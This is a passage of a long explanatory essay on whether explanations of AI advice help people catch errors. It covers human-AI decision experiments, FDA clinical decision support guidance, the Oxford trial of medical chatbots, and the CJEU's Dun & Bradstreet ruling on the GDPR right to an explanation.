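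A second experiment, with 750 new participants and all prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country, produced much the same results. The harm was small, however. According to a calculation from the paper's statistical tables, whether participants could see the formula explains less than 1% of the variation in how far they moved from the prediction for the three-bathroom apartment in the first experiment, and about 3% in the second. The experiments are weak evidence that visible formulas are dangerous, but they are a serious problem for anyone who recommends such formulas to help users catch mistakes, because the expected benefit did not appear.

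### Why a visible formula might hide a mistake

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they heard that there was a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their prices. This allowed the researchers to measure how far the advice moved people:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5, because she moved halfway to the prediction. Weight of advice again did not differ significantly between the visible two-fact model and the hidden eight-fact model. It also didn't matter whether the researchers presented the hidden model as a model or as a human expert. But this time, people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes as well as everyone else did.

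Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the change. One is information overload, in which people busy with the numbers in a formula may fail to notice that the apartment itself is strange. People who had already priced the apartment on their own had looked at it properly at least once.

The other reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final price while looking at their own guess of what the model would predict. People with the formula guessed accurately, so for the three-bathroom apartment the figure in front of them was much too high. People without the formula wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and their lower guesses may have pulled their final prices down to a sensible level.

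The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step to remove that anchor. It used only the two-fact model and added a trap apartment with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, for which the formula gives $1,140,000. Half the participants saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which they should take into account.

Without the message, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated predictions than people who did not, as before. They had made no guess this time, so anchoring on one cannot fully explain the effect. With the message, people moved further from the inflated predictions, and the formula no longer made a significant difference. The gap almost disappeared for the three-bathroom apartment from the earlier experiments. The result for the smaller apartment is less certain (p = 0.10), so a modest disadvantage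 may have remained.

The experiment is good evidence that attention was the problem. "Overload" may be too strong a word, though, for a formula with three numbers. A simpler possibility is that the formula led people to look at the wrong things. It includes bathrooms and floor area but not bedrooms, and people could notice the mistake only by comparing bathrooms with bedrooms. The red message would have helped in either case.

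It also required someone to know in advance which apartments were strange. The researchers propose training a second model to flag unusual cases, asking users for their own estimate first, or hiding the formula until a user asks for it. They also point out that the visible formula helped them find the model's weakness. They saw that it valued each bathroom at $350,000 and designed the misleading cases around that figure. Participants received a flat fee of $1 to $2.50 regardless of accuracy, so they had little reason to investigate. Professionals, or people with money at stake, might have checked more carefully.

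### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Many explanations give reasons for a particular answer instead of showing the formula a model uses, and these seem to affect people differently. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested AI help with judging whether reviews were positive or negative and with answering law-school admission questions. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each could correct the other's mistakes. People with AI help could do better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

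This is what one would expect if an explanation is an argument for the answer it accompanies. When the answer is wrong, the reader receives reasons to believe it and usually none to doubt it. The explanation then makes the answer more plausible unless she can spot a flaw in the argument.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a current language model, GPT-5.1. In the experiment, 240 people with some experience of used cars judged whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had already judged each listing once from the photographs, once from the technical details, and once from both together. All participants saw the combined verdict. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, some saw short written explanations, and some saw both. The researchers chose the listings so that the combined verdict was right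 75% of the time, according to three car experts.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Plus separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Plus an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Plus separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

As the last column shows, people who saw everything made more correct decisions than people who saw only the verdict, but they rejected wrong advice less often. They did better overall because they agreed with the AI more, and the AI was usually right. Someone who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have been correct 75% of the time.

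People shown the fuller display (last row) followed right advice 9.6 percentage points more often than people in the first row, but they also rejected wrong advice 8.4 points less often. If behaviour changed in the same way with a system that was right less than about 47% of the time, the fuller display would lower people's accuracy. An organisation that tests an explanation only by counting correct decisions could therefore approve it with an accurate system and then use it with an inaccurate one.

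Averaged across the groups, explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate at which people rejected wrong advice fell slightly, from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this could easily be chance. Separate verdicts produced a statistically significant drop in that rate, from 41.9% to 35.8%. The study was too small to detect modest effects reliably, so it does not prove that explanations are harmless when the AI is wrong. It also found no sign that explanations helped people recognise the AI's mistakes.

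When the two separate verdicts agreed, showing them led participants to follow right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) but to reject wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had arranged for the AI to be just as accurate when the verdicts disagreed. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice. Seeing the verdicts disagree hardly changed participants' decisions. They had no feedback to teach them whether disagreement was a warning sign, which it may well be in other systems.

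### Professionals who see an explanation

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested 410 human resources managers in Germany, who might be expected to use explanations better than people on a crowdsourcing site because they know the subject. The managers used a dashboard that ranked job applicants, which the researchers had copied from a commercial product. An advertisement for that product showed a candidate ranked first, with an A grade, although the candidates below had a much better "skill match". Nothing on the screen explained why.

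Each manager rated the plain dashboard and then a version with one kind of explanation: the important features, a counterfactual, or the general criteria behind the ranking. The managers also answered yes, no or "you can't tell" to five statements about what the dashboard showed, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills".

All three explanations raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but mostly did not improve their understanding. The ranking criteria lowered scores among managers with low, medium and high AI literacy, from between 2.5 and 2.7 correct answers to between 2.0 and 2.2. Guessing at random among the three answers would give an average of about 1.7. Counterfactuals lowered the scores of managers with low AI literacy from 2.93 to 2.36 and did not significantly change the scores of the others.

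The only large gain was among managers with high AI literacy, whose average score rose from 1.98 to 3.35 with the list of important features. But Kalff and Simbeck note that this group had started unusually low. Similar managers in the other groups scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same plain dashboard, so part of the gain may be a return to normal. Managers also rated their own AI literacy, and those who rated themselves highest did not understand the plain dashboard best. Because everyone saw the plain version first, tiredness may have contributed to the falls and practice to the gain. Tiredness less easily explains why managers liked the dashboard more while understanding it less.

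In another study, explanations changed where hospital staff looked. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 ward managers and 4 nurses to accept or decline suggested changes to a shift plan while wearing eye-tracking glasses. Each person saw six suggestions with brief explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

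Participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and felt equally confident either way. But with explanations, they spent 65% of their viewing time on the shift plan, compared with 73% without, and 24% on the advice, compared with 19%. The shift plan was where they could have checked whether a suggestion made sense. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations reassured people and took the place of checking. That is plausible, but the study did not score suggestions as right or wrong, so it cannot show that anyone accepted a bad change as a result. With 16 participants, the evidence is also preliminary.

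The same staff had trouble with a display of uncertainty. The prototype predicted how much care patients would need and drew a band around each forecast, which was wider on days when the forecast was less certain. When asked to find the most uncertain days, many participants picked those where the band was highest instead of widest, even though an on-screen note explained how to read it. They were far better at finding the days that needed a staffing change. Their average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale when the bands appeared, and one participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Lower confidence is a sensible reaction to an uncertain forecast only if people can tell which days are uncertain.

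### How people and AI perform together

The largest summary of such experiments is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024). It combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

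People working with AI usually did better than people alone. They fell short only of the better partner working alone, which is a demanding standard. The combination tended to beat that standard when the person was the better partner, and to fall short when the AI was. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust help with it. The losses were in tasks where people made decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks where they created something, such as a text. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. Mishra and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, which also found that AI advice improved performance but that adding explanations did not improve it further.

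The average covers very different tasks, systems and participants, and journals may be more likely to publish some results than others. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved chatbots that can answer a follow-up question. A small average loss in accuracy also doesn't settle whether a person should decide. A court or an employer may want a person to decide because someone has to be accountable for the decision.

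### Making checking cheaper, or harder to avoid

Explanations have reduced overreliance in some experiments. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. If a task is easy, they can check the answer without an explanation. If an explanation takes as much work to follow as the task itself, they have little reason to read it. Explanations should help most when they make wrong answers to hard tasks easy to spot.

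"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. Solving a large maze takes time, but anyone can follow a route drawn on it and see whether it runs through a wall. When the mazes were hard, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers if they were shown its route than if they were given only its answer. Explanations that were harder to use reduced this overreliance less. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

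This account explains much of what happened in the other studies. A participant who saw the apartment formula could easily check that it gave $1,516,000, but this confirmed only the arithmetic, not whether the formula valued a third bathroom correctly. In the used-car study, a participant who wanted to verify a written reason had to assess the listing again, which was the task she wanted help with.

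Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such designs cognitive forcing. In their experiment, 199 people chose which ingredients to replace in meals to reduce the carbohydrates. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for the AI's choice, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away.

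People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which is a problem for any company that hopes to sell them. The benefits also went mainly to people who enjoy mental effort, so the designs may do least for those most inclined to accept whatever they see. The third apartment experiment is consistent with the reduction in overreliance, since people who had to commit to a price first were not misled by the formula. But it differed from the earlier experiments in other ways, including a shorter practice phase, so the comparison is only suggestive.

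Thinking more independently can also lead people to reject good advice. In the used-car study, participants overruled the AI in 30.5% of cases, and the AI was right in about two-thirds of those cases. Forcing people to think helps most if they can tell good advice from bad, which depends on what they know and what the system shows them.

### What a person needs to catch an error

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. Mishra and colleagues use this idea to interpret their own results. Their explanations and separate verdicts showed how the AI had reached its conclusion, but gave participants no new evidence about the car. The red message in the apartment experiment contained nothing about the model. It pointed to a fact already on the screen, that the apartment had three bathrooms but only one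 bedroom, which people can recognize as unusual from everyday experience.

Explanations that look alike can also differ in whether the reader can check them. "Reduction of overstaffing" restates the purpose of a suggestion. "Six nurses are on the late shift on Tuesday, and the forecast calls for four" would be almost as short, and a ward manager could check the first number against the plan and the second against her knowledge of the ward. The sale prices of three similar cars would help a used-car buyer judge the asking price more than a paragraph on why it seems fair.

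Explanations of language models also differ in how easily a reader can check them. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes highlights, which mark the parts of a text that mattered most to the output, from free-text explanations and chains of written reasoning steps. Free text is easier to read, but it can go beyond the source. Highlights point the reader to specific words in the source, though single words may be of little use. In Sun's example, a system that checks a claim against a piece of evidence might highlight "Rodney" and "California". Highlighting these words separately does not show that the "Rodney" in the claim matches the one in the evidence. If the system links the two mentions, a reader can compare them to see whether they refer to the same person.

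Such a link is useful even if it does not fully describe what the model did, because the reader is checking the claim, not the model. Faithfulness to the model still matters to someone who wants to know whether a system used race, or whether it will fail on the next case. To catch an error in the present case, a decision-maker needs a specific statement that could turn out to be false and something to compare it with. A ward manager can compare it with her shift plan and years of experience. People who know little about the subject need to receive evidence they can understand along with the advice. That evidence has to come from somewhere other than the system, or they will only be comparing its answer with itself.

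## Medical advice for clinicians and for patients

In US law, whether medical software counts as a regulated device can depend on who reads its advice and whether that reader can check it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software if, among other conditions, a health professional can review the basis for its recommendations. A program that gives the same recommendations to a patient is not exempt. Companies may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell a regulated device.

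### The four conditions

Software must meet four conditions to qualify for the exemption. The FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that does not bind companies or the agency.

1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from sensors. It may use a single blood glucose result, but not a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor.
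2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

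The first condition alone keeps much of medical AI under regulation, including programs that read X-rays or heart traces. The fourth is the one about explanation. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers tell the professional:

- which professionals and which patients the software is for;
- what information it uses and how to obtain it;
- how they built and tested the algorithm, on what data and with what results, in plain language;
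- which facts about this patient matter to the recommendation, and which data are missing or look wrong.

The FDA expects this even if the software is complex or proprietary. A company may disclose as little as Northpointe did about COMPAS, but its product then counts as a medical device.

Two of the FDA's examples show how it decides which programs are exempt. The first program, which is exempt, lists treatment options for patients with kidney failure. The doctor can see which clinical guideline it follows, how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and whether any expected data were missing. The second suggests what to do after a routine mammogram, using the patient's records and the radiologist's written findings. The doctor learns that the developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics and sees a summary of its performance. But she does not learn exactly what information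 it takes from the record, how the cases were spread across groups such as women with dense breasts, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The FDA treats this program as a device because she cannot judge whether its results apply to her patient.

The professional also needs time to review the advice. A program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, still counts as a medical device partly because the warning requires immediate action. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, a form of overreliance that it says gets worse when people have to act urgently.

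Software for patients and carers fails the third condition because the Act mentions only health professionals. The FDA gives the example of a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes. Even a clear explanation would not make that program exempt. But under separate FDA policies, some lower-risk health software can reach users without the agency's review. Whether a product counts as a device also depends on what its maker intends it for, and the guidance includes no example of a general-purpose chatbot.

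### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its September 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The FDA reads the third condition as covering programs that offer options to a professional, so a program that gives one specific recommendation does not meet it. The most important change is that the agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

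The new policy benefits, for example, software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The 2022 version treated a risk score for a specific disease as grounds for regulation. The benefit does not extend to a program that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours, or one that adds genetic data with no established relevance. The FDA also moved its general discussion of urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, where it considers whether the professional has time to check the advice.

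Lawyers and insurers disagree about how much the FDA's revised guidance changes. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the clarifications as helpful but not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. The insurer Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* describes a significant relaxation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without seeking public comment.

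The requirement to show the basis for a recommendation still applies, and it matters more now that a doctor may receive a single recommendation instead of a list of treatments. Choosing from a list forces her to think about the patient, but she can simply accept a single recommendation, so the explanation has to prompt her to question it.

### Whether clinicians catch bad advice

The exemption makes sense only if a professional who can see the basis for a bad recommendation is likely to reject it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested a similar assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. Participants judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination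 of these.

For some cases, participants also saw an AI model's assessment. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One, for instance, diagnosed pneumonia in patients because they were 80 or older. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the X-ray marking the areas that had most influenced the model. Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
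|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted areas with little relevance to the diagnosis, so participants could have noticed that something was wrong. But showing the heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven percentage points of accuracy lost, and even that difference could be due to chance. Clinicians who could diagnose nearly three-quarters of the cases by themselves still followed bad advice when the heat maps showed its weakness.

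Later research has added little support for explanations of this kind. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, rated only 8 of the studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a map of the pixels that had influenced it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. The further rise to 88.5% with the map was not significant, and because the neurosurgeons saw the map last, even that small gain could have come from looking at the same scan again.

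Explanations have done better in some studies, including *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. But that experiment included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so accuracy may have improved only because people agreed with the AI more, as they did with the used-car listings. The paper acknowledges that agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications.

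None of this evidence tests the FDA's rule directly. The programs in the first two studies analysed images, so they would fail the first condition whatever their makers disclosed. Heat maps also differ from most of what the FDA asks developers to show. A heat map shows a doctor which parts of an image influenced the model, but she still has to work out whether the model was wrong to rely on them. The kidney program shows her a guideline and the patient's details, so she can compare them and has a good chance of noticing if the program has missed an allergy.

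The assumption behind the rule is therefore most plausible for software that applies published guidelines, at least while doctors keep the skills to judge it, and less plausible for statistical models. A description of the training data may show a doctor that a model generally suits patients like hers, but it will rarely show that the model is wrong about a particular patient. The FDA currently says only that some developers may need to do usability testing. It could learn more by asking developers to include some wrong recommendations in a test and count how many the intended users reject.

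### The Oxford trial of chatbots

Patients already use chatbots to decide whether they need care. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, in which 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten invented medical scenarios each, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The scenarios described symptoms, medical history and daily life, and included irrelevant details, as a real patient's account would.

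Participants chose the service they needed, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, had listed the relevant conditions, and naming at least one of these counted as correct.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group provided 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

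| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, while the models alone did so in 94.9% on average. The control group did significantly better than the participants who used the models, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. For example, if chatbot users were right a third of the time, those odds would mean the control group was right about 47% of the time.

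The chatbot users chose the right service in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. The models were also much worse at choosing a service than at naming conditions. When tested alone, they chose the right service only 56.3% of the time on average, so even a participant who described everything and followed the advice exactly would often have chosen the wrong one.

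### How the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Participants added symptoms later in 7 of the 16, sometimes because the model asked. A doctor would normally ask for the missing information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the doctor's questions were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases.

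Small differences in wording could also greatly change the model's advice. Two participants with the scenario about bleeding around the brain both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, one wrote of the "worst headache ever" and was told to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the model advised them to lie down in a dark room. A layperson has no reason to think that these two descriptions differ in any important way, and the second participant had no way of finding out that different wording would have changed the advice.

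Other errors came from the models. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number. In two conversations, a model first gave a correct answer but added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details.

Participants who received a correct suggestion often failed to choose it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final answers listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct. This is only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions, so participants' own judgment added very little. One would expect this from people who had no medical knowledge to compare the suggestions with.

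When the researchers asked participants to explain their choices, two seemed to have treated the chatbot like a person, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another participant apparently held back some symptoms and later used them to test the model's suggestions. This was a clever way for a non-expert to check the model independently, but it meant the model lacked information it might have needed.

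The usual ways of testing medical AI would have missed these failures. The models generally got passing scores on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, but those scores largely failed to predict how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues also repeated the trial with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants, and did not have difficulty with the same scenarios.

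### Whether newer models have solved the problem

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and its results appeared in February 2026. By then OpenAI had phased out the version of GPT-4o used in the study. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who says current models are significantly better at health questions, based on the company's internal data. It also quotes Ethan Goh of Stanford University, who cautions that people may ask about an invented illness differently than about their own.

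Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford study with 2026 models, although the researchers plan similar studies in other countries and languages. Newer models have had mixed results in tests without human users. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 cases to 22 versions of ChatGPT, ten times each. The best version chose correctly between emergency care, ordinary care and self-care 74% of the time. Newer versions were not better overall, though models that reason before answering had improved at recognising when self-care was enough.

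In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that advises users on how urgently to see a clinician. Researchers soon tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. According to *CARE-Bench*, the feature recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home. In borderline cases, its advice also changed substantially, mostly towards less urgent care, if the user mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms.

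Part of this poor performance may come from the way researchers wrote the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that five leading models from early 2026, tested on 17 scenarios, chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time in the structured format and 70.1% of the time when the messages sounded more like those of real patients.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 was the best of three models at answering patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk situations. The claim that newer models are better has some support, but these studies do not show that these models are safe enough to decide alone whether someone needs emergency care.

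Changing how a chatbot converses may help more than waiting for a better model. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned users to chatbots with five different sets of instructions. Those told to ask follow-up questions identified possible causes more accurately than one that let users decide what to mention. A fixed list of standard medical questions worked about as well as letting the chatbot choose its own. Users seem willing to accept the extra questions. In the studies behind *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), lay people valued a chatbot that asked for more information, even if they had to wait several turns for an answer.

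Follow-up questions help when users leave out information, but not when users receive two or three suggestions and cannot tell which is right.

### Explanation or proof of accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London thinks medicine should worry less about explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he argues that doctors already rely on many treatments they cannot explain. They used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still unclear. They have good reason to use these drugs because tests have shown they work.

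Medical explanations have also often been wrong. Doctors have adopted treatments because of a convincing theory about the body, and trials later found that the treatments were useless or harmful. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, verifying that a system gives accurate results can matter more than explaining how it produces them. The chest X-ray experiment fits his argument, because testing the biased models on elderly patients would have exposed a fault that most clinicians who saw a heat map failed to act on.

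Unlike a drug, an AI system may change after its trial. Companies replace chatbots every few months, and Kopka and colleagues' results show that a newer version isn't necessarily more accurate. London's position would require new tests whenever a model changes in a way that could affect its advice. Those tests would be expensive, and some results would arrive after the company had withdrawn the version tested.

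A good average result also leaves a doctor unsure what to do when the advice seems wrong for a particular patient, which is Rudin's objection to black-box models in general. London could reply that the doctor may be mistaken, and that overruling an accurate system could harm patients. Trials can measure whether doctors improve on a system when they overrule it.

Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch raise a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021). They argue that a patient has to make treatment decisions based on her own values, and that a doctor who cannot explain a recommendation cannot properly discuss it with her. This is a strong argument against a system that gives only a recommendation, such as "operate". It is weaker when the doctor can describe the likely benefits and harms of each treatment from other evidence, because a patient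 choosing between surgery and living with pain needs that information more than an explanation of how the model reached its recommendation.

The Oxford trial shows that proof of accuracy has to include how well people and the system perform together, ideally measured by what happens to patients. A label stating that the chatbots identified relevant conditions 95% of the time would have been true, but it would have badly misled the people who used them.

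*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial of this kind in 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, to work with or without help from a language model, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI help and 2.0% in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the result was compatible with no effect (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). They found no sign that the system was unsafe and concluded that any benefit was probably modest, which a health ministry could not have learned from explanations of the model's outputs.

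### What a patient can use

A patient using a chatbot alone has less basis for judging its advice than a clinical officer does. She can ask it to explain the advice, and it will give fluent medical reasons, but these may not be the reasons that led to its answer. Even if they are, she usually cannot tell whether they are good reasons.

Performance figures are easier to understand, and lay people in Jin and colleagues' interviews often chose them when deciding how much to trust a system. But a patient cannot easily apply them to her own case. Suppose she knows that ChatGPT Health underestimated about half of the emergencies in a test. To use that fact, she would have to know whether she is having an emergency, which is what she wanted to find out. The figures are more useful to a regulator or health service deciding whether to offer the system.

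A clear instruction is probably most useful to patients deciding whether to seek care, provided that it depends on something they can observe. The standard warnings in many medical apps don't include one. For example, the chatbot in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which helps people prepare for an appointment, displays a notice telling them to call emergency services in a medical emergency. That is sensible, but patients still have to recognise the emergency themselves.

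"Go to hospital now if this is the worst headache you have ever had, or if your neck is stiff" is more helpful, because the patient can compare it with her own symptoms without knowing any medicine. It also makes up for a poor description. The participant who wrote only of a "terrible" headache would have learned which details mattered. The chatbot could also list the symptoms it has taken into account, so that the patient can add any that are missing.

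Developers can base such instructions on rules that doctors have already checked. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) presents a chatbot that guides patients using 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. A clinician can inspect the route it took through a flowchart, although the patient sees only a conversation. In tests, the chatbot included a suitable flowchart in its top three choices 95.29% of the time and followed the charts correctly 99.10% of the time. But the patients in these tests were simulated, and the Oxford results are a good reason not to assume that real patients would do as well.

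Instructions can also be too cautious. A chatbot that sends everyone with a headache to hospital will miss few emergencies, but it will waste many people's time and add to emergency department crowding. Developers therefore have to count both kinds of error among real users and decide how many unnecessary visits are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency. That decision affects patients, but they cannot tell from the instruction how the developers made it.

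## A refused phone contract and the European right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer because an automated credit assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. The customer, whom the courts call CK, wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had made the assessment, had reached that result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled that she had a right to an explanation and described what it must contain.

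The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. When the decision is based on a contract or on agreement, the person can give their own view, contest the result, and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 lets them request "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the main question in the case was what those words mean.

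### What the company told her

Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient because CK could not understand from it how the company had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, held that the company had done enough. CK had received nothing new since the ruling, and she went back to court.

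The Administrative Court in Vienna now had to work out exactly what the company owed her. It appointed an expert, who listed:

- the personal data that the company had used, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the company had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value (for example, if everyone aged 30 to 39 counts alike).

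The expert also wanted the company to disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's so she could check whether its explanation was accurate.

The score that Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK indicated very good credit, yet the actual profiling had led to her being refused a phone contract of €10 a month. This mismatch gave the Vienna court a reason to care about checking. It reasoned that if nobody could test an explanation, any company could meet its duty to explain with a false one. It asked the Court of Justice how much CK was entitled to know and whether trade secrecy could limit that.

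### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice answered that CK can require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise, accessible and easy to understand, and it must let her tell which of her data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them. A company must give this explanation even if its calculation is complicated.

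The Court reached this result largely by considering the purpose of the right. A person has to understand the reasons for an automated decision before she can give her view of it or contest it. The Court therefore held that a company cannot simply send her the whole formula or describe every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

If CK had received a formula with sixty inputs, or a long description of sixty steps, she could not have told which few inputs had led to the refusal. She would not have known whether to complain about a wrong address, an unfair factor, or a bill she had in fact paid.

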